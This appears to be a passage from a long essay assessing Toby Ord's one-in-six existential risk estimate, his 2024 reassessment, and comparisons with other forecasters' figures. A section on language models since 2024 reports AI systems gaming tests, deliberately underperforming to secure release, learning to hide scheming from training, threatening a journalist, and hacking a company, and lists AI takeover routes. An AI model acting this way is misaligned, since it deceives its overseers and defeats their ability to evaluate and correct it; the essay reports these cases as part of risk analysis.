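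One commenter on Aird's post doubted that unknown dangers could have a 3% chance of killing everyone, because we should then often see smaller versions that kill a tenth of the population, and we don't. Others replied that most of these dangers would come from technologies that don't exist yet. That explains why there have been no small versions so far, but it isn't a reason to choose 1 in 30.

Ord's comparison with earlier forecasters is about what share of the danger is still unknown, which in his table is a little under a fifth. His estimate for unforeseen risks should therefore depend on his other estimates. Someone who thinks his figures for AI and engineered pandemics are ten times too high should probably reduce the figure for unforeseen risks as well, because it would be a share of a much smaller total.

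### From the separate estimates to one in six

The separate estimates add up to 19%. As with Bostrom's hazards, adding is correct if each number is the chance that a particular danger is the one that ruins our future. If they are independent risks instead, we have to multiply the chances of escaping them, as with Leslie's dangers:

1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × …) ≈ 18%

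An 18% risk is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to one in six. A 19% risk is 1 in 5.3, which rounds to one in five.

The dangers probably aren't independent. A world whose governments cooperate well, for example, would be safer from both AI and engineered diseases. Catastrophes would then tend to occur in the same possible futures, which lowers the total risk because humanity can lose its future only once. As an extreme case, suppose there is an even chance that humanity is careless, which doubles every estimate in the table, or careful, which reduces them all to zero. The average for each danger stays the same. The total risk is about 33.5% in the careless world and zero in the careful one, for an average of 16.8%. That is almost exactly one in six, and only about one percentage point lower than if the dangers were independent.

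The estimate for AI matters far more, because it supplies 53% of the sum. Without it, the combined risk falls from 18% to about 9%. Readers who accept the critics' argument that Ord inflated the estimates for both AI and engineered pandemics might remove both, which leaves about 5.6%, nearly all of it from unforeseen and other human-made risks. The seven estimates that draw most on the survival record or on detailed science add up to only 0.3%, so about 98% of the sum rests mainly on Ord's judgment.

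Koehler noticed that the estimates rise as the dangers become less familiar, and Ord agreed. A new danger has no long record that could show it is rare. Ord added that new evidence could change his largest estimates the most.

### How far off the estimates may be

In the table's caption, Ord wrote that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means between about 3% and 30%. If only the AI estimate is wrong, the total could be from 12% to 36%. Tripling only the risk from nuclear war adds less than 0.2 percentage points. If all the estimates are three times too high, the total is about 6%, and if all are three times too low, it is about 47%.

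Aird's first reaction was "Only a factor of 3?!" A commenter suggested that the factor comes from rounding. If Ord rounded a probability to the nearest power of ten, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, the original can't have been more than √10, or about 3.2, times higher or lower. This explanation may be right for most of the table, but 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 aren't powers of ten. Rounding also explains only the difference between Ord's first guess and the number he printed, not how far his guess may be from what better evidence would support.

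Aird seems to be right that a factor of three is too narrow, at least if Ord meant it as a limit, though Ord's phrase "could easily be" leaves room for larger errors. Ord treated 2% and 10%, which differ by a factor of five, as similar estimates of the risk from AI. Other people who have thought about these dangers disagree with him by more than that. Aird later compiled a database of existential risk estimates, which includes the informal 2008 poll that Bostrom cited. The median estimate in that poll was 1% for extinction through nuclear war by 2100. That is ten times Ord's figure, although extinction is a narrower event than existential catastrophe and the poll covered a slightly shorter period. Ord had also argued, with Hillerbrand and Sandberg, that a small probability is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it.

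Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI could be a hundred times too high, but it can't be a hundred times too low. He described the estimate as an average over the answers that a much better informed person might give. Suppose those answers are 1%, 4% and 25%, all equally likely. Their average is 10%, but two of the three are lower than that. A reader can therefore think that further research will probably lower Ord's estimate and still agree that 10% is the right one to use now.

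### What Ord assumed people would do

In the book, Ord compares business as usual to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he expects humanity to remove one of them before pulling the trigger. In the interview, he put the total risk under business as usual at about one in three. Doubling every estimate in the table gives a combined risk of 33.5%, so his figure is consistent with human efforts halving each danger, though Ord didn't say they would all fall equally.

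Ord expects a response mainly because the danger will become harder to ignore. He thought neither advanced AI nor engineered pandemics was likely to cause an existential catastrophe within the next year. As these technologies mature, he thinks people will see how powerful they are, and there will probably be some near misses. He also believes the arguments are strong enough to persuade the public if someone presents them well.

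The effort to track asteroids is one encouraging precedent. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and in 1980 they proposed that one had killed the dinosaurs. Researchers then won bipartisan support in the US Congress for a programme that has since found most of the dangerous asteroids. Two popular films and a comet that hit Jupiter helped to strengthen public interest. But when Koehler asked whether the same could happen with other existential risks, Ord said he was "not that optimistic". He thought the asteroid researchers had been lucky with the comet and the films. Wiblin added that the dangers from AI and biotechnology are much easier to dispute than the effects of a falling rock. These doubts make it less obvious that human efforts will halve the risk.

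Ord didn't use one in three as his main estimate because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that safety spending stays at its present level or keeps growing at its present rate. An ordinary probability doesn't have this problem. He did say one in three might be the better headline figure in one respect, because it shows how much risk people could remove if they really tried.

Someone who agrees with Ord about the technology but expects no extra effort to reduce the risks would put the risk closer to one in three. Ord has since reviewed how the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI have changed.

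## Ord's 2024 reassessment

Ord reviewed four of the largest risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave at an effective altruism conference in February 2024, about five years after he finished most of *The Precipice*. He concluded that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction. He gave no new probability for any of the four risks or for existential risk overall.

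### Climate change

The damage from climate change depends on how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon causes, and how much harm the warming does. Ord reported good news about the first two.

Many of the direst climate predictions assume RCP 8.5, the worst of the original four standard emissions scenarios. Ord said it was now clear that the world isn't on that path and is heading for somewhere between the two lowest scenarios. Many people had hoped for faster emissions cuts, but moving away from the worst cases still lowers existential risk, because much of that risk comes from them.

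The other good news concerned climate sensitivity, how much the planet would warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The direct effect is only about 1.2°C, but water vapour and clouds add an amount that is hard to estimate. In the book, Ord used a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C from the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists. That range had hardly changed in forty years, and it left about a one in six chance of a higher figure. The panel's latest assessment narrows the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C, and gives a 95% chance that the figure is below 5°C.

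Ord pointed out that the estimated risk from climate change fell for two different reasons. People lowered their emissions, which made the world safer. Scientists also learned that the climate had probably never been as sensitive as they feared, which lowered the estimate without making the world any safer.

The distinction affects how far an estimate like Ord's should move. His figures already allowed for the efforts he expected people to make, so only emissions cuts beyond those he expected are a reason to lower them. A surprising measurement should be taken into account in full.

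Ord's talk didn't cover new evidence about how much harm a given amount of warming does. A reader later pointed out that the IPCC now expects serious damage at lower temperatures than it used to. Ord, who hadn't seen this, agreed that it looked like bad news and said that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate change too. The reader still thought the good news probably outweighed the bad.

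### Nuclear war

In *The Precipice*, Ord had called it almost unthinkable that any two great powers would fight each other within the decade. After Russia invaded Ukraine, some people in the West called for a no-fly zone, which could have led American and Russian forces to shoot at each other, and both governments threatened devastating nuclear retaliation. Ord didn't think the danger had reached the level of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it had eased by the time he spoke, but it was still much worse than anyone had expected when he was writing the book.

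He also expected a new arms race. New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. The Biden administration had renewed it at the last minute, and the two countries couldn't renew it again. The world's stockpiles had been shrinking since 1986, and Ord now thought they would most likely grow. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped paying for it, and experts were leaving the field.

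Ord was right about the treaty, which expired in February 2026 with no successor in place. How much this matters depends on how many weapons the two countries now build. His estimate was low partly because scientists know of no way for a war with today's arsenals to kill everyone. A modest build-up wouldn't change that, at least for fallout, which would take about ten times as many weapons to kill everyone.

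Even a large change in Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war would hardly affect his total. Suppose that worse relations raise the chance of a full-scale nuclear war from his 5% to 10%, and larger arsenals raise the chance that such a war destroys humanity's potential from his 2% to 3%. The risk from nuclear war would triple from 0.1% to 0.3%, but the total would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points.

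The invasion of Ukraine probably matters more for the other dangers. Ord had attributed 1.7 percentage points of the total risk to great-power war, mostly through its effect on those dangers. If such a war is now 50% more likely than he thought, and its contribution grows in proportion, the total rises by almost 0.9 points. Ord didn't make this adjustment in the talk.

### Pandemics

Ord thought Covid-19, though never an existential risk itself, had exposed how badly prepared the world was for one. He had written in the book that people would unite against a clear and present danger, such as an asteroid heading for Earth. During the pandemic they did so for a few months, then divided along the usual national and political lines. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which he had held in very high regard, disappointed him. Biosecurity experts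 had expected governments to spend too much on preventing the next pandemic for a while and then lose interest, but in Britain and the United States even the initial spending was weak.

This undermines Ord's total more than he suggested. His estimate of one in six is half his figure for business as usual because it assumes that people will respond to the danger, partly as a result of near misses. Covid was the kind of warning that should have produced such a response. If human efforts reduce each danger by only a quarter instead of half, the total is about 26%.

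The good news was mostly about technology. Developing a vaccine for a new disease had never taken less than about ten years, and experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least two, but scientists had several within one year. Ord was also excited about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody has seen before. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could stop many diseases from spreading indoors. Unlike most biological research, these methods help defenders without helping attackers, and they require little change in people's behaviour.

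Chinese scientists used metagenomic sequencing to identify the new virus in a patient who entered hospital in Wuhan on 26 December 2019. Ord had assumed China lacked this technology and said it would otherwise have recognised the virus in 2019. He accepted the correction and was puzzled that the discovery hadn't led to a stronger response. The episode suggests that early detection is less useful than he had hoped unless officials act on it.

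Ord was also surprised that scientists were still making viruses more dangerous to study them, much as they had before the pandemic, which he thought such research might well have caused. In the talk, he described this work as one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had worried him most. That is hard to reconcile with his 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, in which he attributed little of the existential risk to such research.

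AI could make all of this worse. Ord expected language models to help more people learn how to engineer a disease. As in Rees's argument about small groups, the more people who can cause a catastrophe, the more likely it is that one of them wants to.

### Artificial intelligence

When Ord was writing the book, the most advanced AI systems learned by playing games such as Go against themselves. They relentlessly pursued winning and had no information about human values. By 2024, the most advanced systems were language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of human writing. Ord thought this made them safer in some ways.

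A language model isn't necessarily an *agent*, a system that takes actions to reach a goal. So the danger Ord had focused on in the book, an AI that seizes power to pursue its own ends, didn't directly apply. He expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of language models, but they didn't have to. Developers might use AI that isn't an agent to help with safety research, or governments might ban advanced agents. Language models had also been trained on about a trillion words, including countless descriptions of people judging one another's behaviour. This gave them plenty of information about human values, and the remaining problem was getting them to act on those values.

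Ord also thought that progress might slow down near the human level, which is special for models trained on human writing because it is the level of the text. Without some new approach, he said, such models might not surpass the best people in each field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had instead predicted that AI would pass quickly through the range of human ability, reasoning that there was nothing special about that range.

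By 2024, the race to build more powerful AI had become a contest between some of the world's largest companies. Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to challenge Google's search business, and released a chatbot that threatened a journalist with revenge for a negative story. Ord thought the chatbot was only imitating a character who wanted revenge. But he feared that companies like these understood the risks less well than the AI laboratories did, and would push the laboratories to release systems too early.

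Governments had also begun to act. Within 16 months, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a British summit on the risks of AI. Ord called this an amazing shift. His estimate had already assumed that people would respond, so only some of the shift is a reason to lower it. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

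### Why he gave no new total

Ord knew that his audience wanted new numbers, but he explained that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed by that much. The table shows how much the total would change if only one estimate changed.

| Change to one estimate | Effect on the total, in percentage points | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from climate change disappears | −0.1 | 18% |
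| Risk from nuclear war triples | +0.2 | 18% |
| Risk from engineered pandemics halves | −1.4 | 16% |
| Risk from engineered pandemics doubles | +2.8 | 21% |
| Risk from AI halves | −4.6 | 13% |
| Risk from AI doubles | +9.1 | 27% |

Ord's reason is a good one for climate change and nuclear war, because a change of 0.2 percentage points is too small to require a new total.

Rounding to the nearest factor of ten is a poor reason to leave the AI estimate unchanged, because it turns every probability from about 3% to 32% into 1 in 10. Total existential risk would be about 12% at the bottom of that range and 38% at the top. Ord's estimate for AI could therefore double without changing the number in his table, even though the total would rise from about one in six to more than one in four.

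Doubling the estimate from 10% to 20% wouldn't take overwhelming evidence. It would change the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, which requires a Bayes factor of 2.25. Moving the estimate out of the range that rounds to 1 in 10, to the nearest power of ten, would take a factor of a little over 4 upwards or about 3.4 downwards.

The difficulty is knowing what factor to give any particular event. Ord didn't say how much more likely Microsoft's chatbot was to threaten a journalist if AI is going to ruin our future than if it isn't, and it is hard to see how anyone could work that out. Several pieces of evidence that each deserve a factor of 1.5, some raising the estimate and some lowering it, could easily leave it near where it started.

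The absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over a century, the chance of getting through the first five years is 99.5%, and Ord expected most of the danger to come later than that. Several years in which people kept control of AI systems more capable than themselves would be much stronger evidence, but by then humanity would already have lived through much of the danger the estimate covers.

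### Language models since 2024

Companies did turn language models into agents. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Ord said the models had become "more like agents again", which he found sad. Developers had started to combine training on text with reinforcement learning, the method behind the earlier game-playing systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

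Ord described some of the results. Models asked to write a program sometimes wrote one that passed the few tests they could see and did nothing else. When Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, examined OpenAI's o3, the model sometimes did badly on purpose after learning that too high a score would prevent its release. In another experiment, OpenAI tried to train this kind of scheming out of a model, but the model kept scheming and learned only to avoid getting caught.

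80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, AI managers were running a real café and a real shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Soon after 80,000 Hours recorded that episode, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The advantage Ord saw in 2024 has therefore mostly gone. Developers could still build advanced AI that isn't an agent, but the leading companies have chosen to build agents as well.

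Ord said in the November interview that reinforcement learning was also taking the models past the human level in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In July 2026 he told Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, that he was impressed by an AI's disproof of a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. But he thought AI still hadn't shown it could choose interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics, which he considered more important than proofs.

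The Erdős disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related, which gave mathematicians new ideas to work with. Ord also told 80,000 Hours that in late 2024 models could solve a couple of per cent of the problems in the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and that by the end of 2025 they could solve nearly all of them. At least in proving theorems, the models did not level off near human ability.

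Ord had allowed for this in 2024 by adding "without some new approach", and reinforcement learning was that approach. He had also thought progress might be slower beyond the human level, but there is little sign of that in mathematics. His argument still has some force for work that nobody can check quickly. An AI can attempt a proof thousands of times in a day, but to learn to run a profitable café by the same method, it would have to run many cafés long enough to see whether each made a profit.

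### Whether Ord has changed the number

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Ord whether his 1 in 10 estimate of the risk from AI had gone up or down, and Ord answered, "I'm not sure." He thought humanity had been lucky that the easiest way to build capable AI was to imitate people, and said that such luck had affected our safety more than any deliberate effort. But he was very concerned about the AI race, and saw evidence that companies would cut corners to win it.

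He also discussed a change that might give people more time. Companies had begun to improve their models by running them for longer on each question, which costs money with each use. The first system to match human workers might then cost $10,000 an hour rather than $1. Researchers could study it for years before anyone could afford to run it in large numbers, although Ord didn't expect it to stay expensive forever.

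In August 2025, on The Trajectory's *Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape* (2025), Ord discussed the limits of training by imitation and how such technical shifts could change the pace of progress. In the November interview he said the case for AI risk was less speculative than when he wrote the book, though some bright people in the field still thought it overblown.

That interview is also relevant to Aird's question about what the 10% covers. Ord listed four ways AI could lead to disaster. An AI could take over, a person could use AI to take over, someone could use its advice to build a weapon that kills everyone, or AI could gradually outcompete people and acquire most of the world's money and power. He didn't know which was most dangerous. His original estimate was for "unaligned" AI, which most clearly describes the first. If the others are about as likely, AI adds considerably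 more to existential risk than that estimate suggests, though his figures for engineered pandemics and dystopias may already include some of the extra risk.

Ord has published one new forecast, but it is about when transformative AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives even odds that this will happen by 2038. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. He gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years after the essay, with 10% on either side.

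His 10% for AI had assumed a 50% chance that AI surpasses humans within a century. The two thresholds aren't quite the same, but replacing the 50% with 90% raises the total to about 25% if nothing else changes. To keep his estimate for AI at 10%, Ord would have to lower the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists from the 20% he gave in 2020 to about 11%. His remarks about lucky technology suggest he may have lowered it, but his remarks about the race suggest the opposite. He doesn't seem to have done this calculation in public.

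In the July 2026 interview, Ord said that AI probably won't improve itself so quickly that its abilities explode, but that the possibility is credible and one of the biggest issues in the field. He wants a moratorium on superintelligence until people decide there is a good case for lifting it. To illustrate how much effort the problem deserves, he also told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He did not mean the 1% as an estimate of the risk. He doesn't appear to have published a new figure for AI, or for existential risk as a whole, since *The Precipice*.

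## Whether the four figures can be compared

Ord's one in six is the newest of the four figures, and people often cite it alongside the other three to argue that serious thinkers agree the risk is high. Bostrom made an early version of this argument. In a copy of his 2006 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Leslie's 30% for extinction within five hundred years appears one sentence before Rees's even odds that civilisation survives this century, so a hurried reader could think they measure the same thing. To compare the figures, we first have to convert them to the same period.

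### The constant-hazard formula

The simplest conversion assumes that the risk is the same in every century. If the risk per century is *r*, humanity's chance of getting through one century is 1 − *r*, and its chance of getting through *n* centuries in a row is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

risk over *n* centuries = 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Ord's one in six risk leaves a five in six chance of getting through a century. The chance of getting through five such centuries in a row is about 40%, so the risk over five centuries is about 60%. Leslie gives a 70% chance of getting through five centuries. The fifth root of 70% is 0.931, which makes his risk about 7% per century. The same method converts Rees's even odds over 97 years into a risk of about 0.7% a year.

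| Author and event | Per year | Per century | Over five centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, human extinction | 0.07% | 7% | 30% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.18% | 17% | 60% |
| Rees, civilisational collapse | 0.7% | 51% | 97% |

Bostrom's 25% isn't in the table because it has no deadline, so there is no *n* to put into the formula. In Aird's (2020) database of estimates, the cells for Bostrom's converted figure contain an error message.

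### When most of the danger comes early

Ord looks more than twice as pessimistic as Leslie in the table, but neither thinks the risk is constant. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* quotes Leslie calling the next century and a half "a period of grave danger". Leslie thought that humans who got through it would have an excellent chance of lasting for very many more millennia. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit held similar views.

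The next table keeps Leslie's 30% over five centuries but puts more of it into the first 150 years.

| Share of the 30% in the first 150 years | Risk in the first century | Risk per century after 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| About a third (constant hazard) | 7% | 7% |
| Two-thirds | 14% | 3.7% |
| Four-fifths | 17% | 2.3% |
| All of it | 21% | 0% |

In the third row, for example, four-fifths of 30% is 24%, so the chance of surviving 150 years is 76%. If the annual risk is constant over that period, the chance of surviving the first 100 years is 83%, which makes the risk for the first century one in six, the same as Ord's.

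Leslie's words best fit the bottom of the table. Even at 2.3% per century, humanity would have only about a 63% chance of lasting another two thousand years, which is too low to call excellent. His estimate of the risk for the first century was therefore probably closer to 20% than to 7%.

The doomsday argument also favours early dates within the five centuries. Bostrom's illustrative population figures imply 150 million births a year. At that rate, the total number of humans ever born would be about 67 billion if humanity ends after 50 years and about 127 billion if it ends after 450 years. At full strength, the argument favours the earlier date by a factor of nearly 2. The argument doesn't give a date by itself, as Greenberg pointed out in *Apocalypse not just now* in the London Review of Books. His example of a "soon" end was 2150, which is close to the end of Leslie's dangerous period.

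The formula misrepresents Ord even more clearly. According to the Journal of Futures Studies, he put the risk during the twentieth century at 1 in 100, so he thinks it has risen steeply. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that there was a decent chance it would start to fall within the next hundred years. He thinks that in this century or the next few, humanity could reach "existential security", a state in which it keeps such risks very low permanently.

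In *The Precipice*, Ord also gives even odds that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and achieves something close to the best future open to it, an estimate Aird lists alongside the one in six. His estimate of the risk for all time therefore can't be more than 50%, so the risk for five centuries must be between 17% and 50%, not 60%. That range includes Leslie's 30%.

In the interview, Ord used the constant-hazard model only as a simple starting point. In that model, humanity's average remaining lifespan in centuries is one divided by the risk per century. This gives six centuries for Ord's figure and about fourteen and a half for Leslie's. Both men thought humanity would probably either end fairly soon or last much longer than these averages.

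The formula can mislead even someone who is sure the risk is constant but doesn't know how high it is. Suppose you think the risk per century is equally likely to be one in three or zero. Your estimate for the first century is one in six, like Ord's. Over five centuries, the risk is 87% in the first case and zero in the second, so your estimate should be about 43%, not the 60% that the formula gives. Surviving the first century would be some evidence for the safer case, so your estimate for the second century should then fall to about 13%.

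### Different events, floors and responses

Assumptions about timing cannot turn an estimate of extinction into an estimate of collapse. The figures cover different outcomes for historical reasons. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) describe how earlier writers mostly studied extinction and the collapse of civilisation, until Bostrom's 2002 paper widened the subject to every kind of existential catastrophe. Leslie and Rees gave figures for the older subjects, and Ord gave one for existential catastrophe.

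*We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020) compares Ord's one in six with Rees's one in two. Ord replied, "We're estimating different things," because civilisation might recover from the collapse Rees had in mind. Ord had talked to Rees and thought Rees would put the chance of extinction below one in six. Lofthouse concluded from this that the risk had grown since 2003, but that doesn't follow. Rees's figure for extinction could be lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe because extinction is a narrower event or because the two men disagree.

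A person can accept both numbers without contradiction. If the chance of collapse is 50% and the chance of existential catastrophe is 17%, then at most about a third of collapses are permanent. The share is smaller if some of Ord's catastrophes, such as rule by an AI, would not involve a collapse.

Three of the four figures are also lower bounds, or close to it, and a lower bound is compatible with any higher number. Someone who puts existential risk at 26% and someone who puts it at 90% would both agree with Bostrom that an estimate below 25% would be misguided.

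Aird's database ignores these differences when it converts eight estimates of total risk with the constant-hazard formula and averages them. The mean of 18% per century is very close to Ord's 17%, but this doesn't show a consensus, because the eight estimates range from about 1% to 51%. The highest is Rees's, which concerns a different event, and leaving it out lowers the mean to 13.5%.

The authors may also have made different assumptions about how people would respond to the danger. Leslie hoped that his readers would work harder to reduce the risks, which suggests that he didn't assume they would when he estimated 30%. If so, his estimate should be compared with Ord's one in three for business as usual, and Ord is again more pessimistic, even if all of Leslie's danger comes in the first 150 years.

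### Where the authors disagree

Bostrom and Ord seem to agree. They have nearly the same event in mind, and Ord's estimate of the risk over all time is between 17% and 50%. It would match Bostrom's 25% if the risk in all later centuries combined were only 10%.

Leslie's total depends on the doomsday argument, which neither Bostrom nor Rees found convincing. Even if all of his original 5% falls in the first 150 years, the risk for the first century is only about 3.4%. Ord assigns almost that much risk to engineered pandemics alone.

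Leslie and Ord can arrive at similar totals while disagreeing about how high the risk is before taking birth ranks into account. Part of this disagreement arises because Ord's estimate covers a wider range of outcomes and follows 24 more years of progress in biotechnology and AI. I doubt that this explains all of it, since Leslie's survey already included engineered diseases and computers that replace humanity.

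Rees and Ord probably disagree too. Ord's headline number is lower, but he probably considers a permanent loss more likely than Rees does. Ord's number is for a permanent loss, while most of Rees's even odds concern disasters that people would survive, and Rees has called extinction very unlikely. Rees hasn't published a figure for permanent loss, so this can't be certain.

A much clearer disagreement involves William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher outside the four who co-founded the charity Giving What We Can with Ord. According to Aird's database, MacAskill put existential risk in the twenty-first century at about 1%. He was estimating the same event as Ord over nearly the same period, and he knew Ord's arguments well. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that MacAskill's position had since become less extreme, but a seventeenfold difference between close colleagues is hard to reconcile with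 the claim that serious thinkers agree.

### Whether the estimates are independent

Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it separately. Suppose you start with a 5% credence that the risk this century is high, and you think a careful author is three times as likely to publish an alarming figure if the risk is high as if it isn't. One such figure raises your credence to 14%. Four figures reached independently multiply the odds by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), which raises your credence to 81%. If the other three authors copied the first, your credence should stay at 14%.

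The real authors fall somewhere in between. Leslie cited Rees in a 1998 essay on cosmology, listed in the London Review of Books' *John Leslie*, and in 1999 he cited a book by Rees on the danger from physics experiments. Neither can have influenced Leslie's 30%, which he published in 1996. Influence in the other direction is more likely. Bostrom had studied Leslie's book closely by 2002, and Ord worked at the institute Bostrom founded and had discussed the risks with Rees. Lofthouse notes that Rees compared a one-in-six gamble to Russian roulette in 2003, but the comparison is too obvious to show that Ord took his number from Rees. Aird warns that the estimates in the database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's.

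*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird worried that readers would anchor too strongly on Ord's table, and admitted to moving "quite significantly" towards Ord's views just from learning them. Deferring to someone who has studied a subject for longer may be sensible, but if Aird then published a total, anyone who counted it as a second opinion would partly be counting Ord twice. Aird therefore asked people to share their "independent impressions", meaning what they would believe setting aside other people's views.

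The separate estimates behind a total can also help reveal anchoring. If two groups agree on the total but not on where the danger comes from, they may have settled on the total first. Readers can compare Ord's table with the informal 2008 poll in this way.

| Danger | Poll median, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 5% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | Less than 2% |
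| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| **Total** | **19%** | **17%** |

The poll's total is close to Ord's, but their figures for nuclear war differ by a factor of ten. This pattern would be expected if Ord, who worked at the institute that ran the poll, had anchored on its total. The totals could also be close because researchers had good reasons between 2008 and 2020 to worry less about nanotechnology and more about AI, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

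To measure anchoring on Ord's figure, researchers could ask a few hundred well-informed people for their estimates, after showing the figure to a random half of them. If both halves gave similar answers, the anchoring would be weak. Some forecasting tournaments already record people's estimates before they see anyone else's. Such records can't rule out a mistake that everyone picked up from the same few books, so it would help to include specialists in biology, computing and nuclear weapons who have never read those books.

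## Whether such judgments count as evidence

A person's estimate of a risk is evidence about that risk only if they would probably have given a different number had the risk been different. Weather forecasters meet this condition, since they give higher chances of rain before wet days than before dry ones. Ord seems to meet it for nuclear war, where he expected a higher figure until he read the research. Critics doubt that anyone meets it for the dangers that make up most of the estimated total, because no author has estimated them by a method that others could repeat.

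### The lack of a method

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of events that might end humanity or its civilisation. Forty-five per cent of its sources, including all those on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

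They also rated ten methods. The table shows their ratings for five of them.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| One person's judgment | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys that average many opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
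| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Large scientific models adapted to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |

These ratings are informal judgments too, so they share some of the weakness of the estimates they grade.

Beard and colleagues put Rees's figure among opinions that come without clear reasoning, next to the extinction risk that the Stern Review assumed. That is a little harsh, since Rees gave plenty of reasons to worry, but he didn't explain why they imply 50% rather than 20%. The review also treats his figure as a probability of human extinction, which it isn't. It classes Bostrom's 25% as a similar judgment, though he seems to have started from formal arguments and then adjusted for what he called the balance of evidence. *The Precipice* came out too late to be included.

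They complained that authors rarely do the easy things that would improve their opinions, but didn't object to opinion itself, which scientists in many fields use when data are scarce. Most people can learn to judge how unsure they are with a few hours of practice, but few authors reported having done this or said how uncertain their estimates were.

Using a model does not guarantee a better estimate. Two groups of scientists used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic through a laboratory accident. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million because they interpreted the historical data differently. Ord's and MacAskill's estimates, made without such a model, differ by a factor of 17.

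### Better ways to form a judgment

Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel compared methods of estimating extinction risk in 2013, and Beard and colleagues took several procedures from them. In the simplest, which Tonn and Stiefel call a holistic assessment, a person thinks carefully about everything relevant and then gives a number. Beard and colleagues regard Rees's and Bostrom's estimates as holistic assessments at best.

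It is better to divide the risk into mutually exclusive causes, estimate the probability of each, and add them up. Ord's table comes close to this. Another option is to imagine particular ways humanity could die out and estimate what share of all possible futures resembles each one, continuing until no important scenario seems to be missing.

The most unusual procedure is *evidential reasoning*, in which the assessor rates how strongly each piece of evidence supports survival and how strongly it supports extinction. The two numbers needn't add up to 100%. In an example from Beard and colleagues, humans' ability to adapt well to new environments gives 30% support to our surviving the next thousand years and 10% to our not surviving. The other 60% is assigned to neither outcome, because adaptability doesn't settle the question.

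Now add a second, made-up piece of evidence. Suppose that the spread of genetic engineering gives 20% support to extinction and leaves 80% uncommitted. A standard formula called Dempster's rule combines the two:

- Multiply each share from the first piece of evidence by each share from the second.
- Discard the combination in which one supports survival and the other supports extinction. This is 30% × 20%, or 6%.
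- Scale up what remains so that it adds up to 100%.

The result is 26% for survival, 23% for extinction and 51% uncommitted. Anyone who disagrees about genetic engineering can change that input and recalculate. These two facts establish little, since they fit any probability of extinction from 23% to 74%. A single estimate, such as a 40% chance of extinction, would hide that range.

Beard and colleagues found that nobody had yet used any of these three improvements well. They most wanted wider use of the *Delphi technique*, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

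### Why nobody can check one in six

In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), the data scientist Steven Stern (not the economist behind the Stern Review) asks what Ord's total means. He explains that we can check a weather forecaster who gives a one in six chance of rain by collecting all the days with that forecast and seeing whether it rained on about a sixth of them. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called *calibration*. Ord's forecast covers one century of one species, so nobody can collect enough cases to check it.

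Even the outcome will reveal little about whose estimate was better. If humanity reaches 2120 without an existential catastrophe, that result will have had a 99% chance under MacAskill's estimate of 1% and about an 83% chance under Ord's. This favours MacAskill by a Bayes factor of only 1.2.

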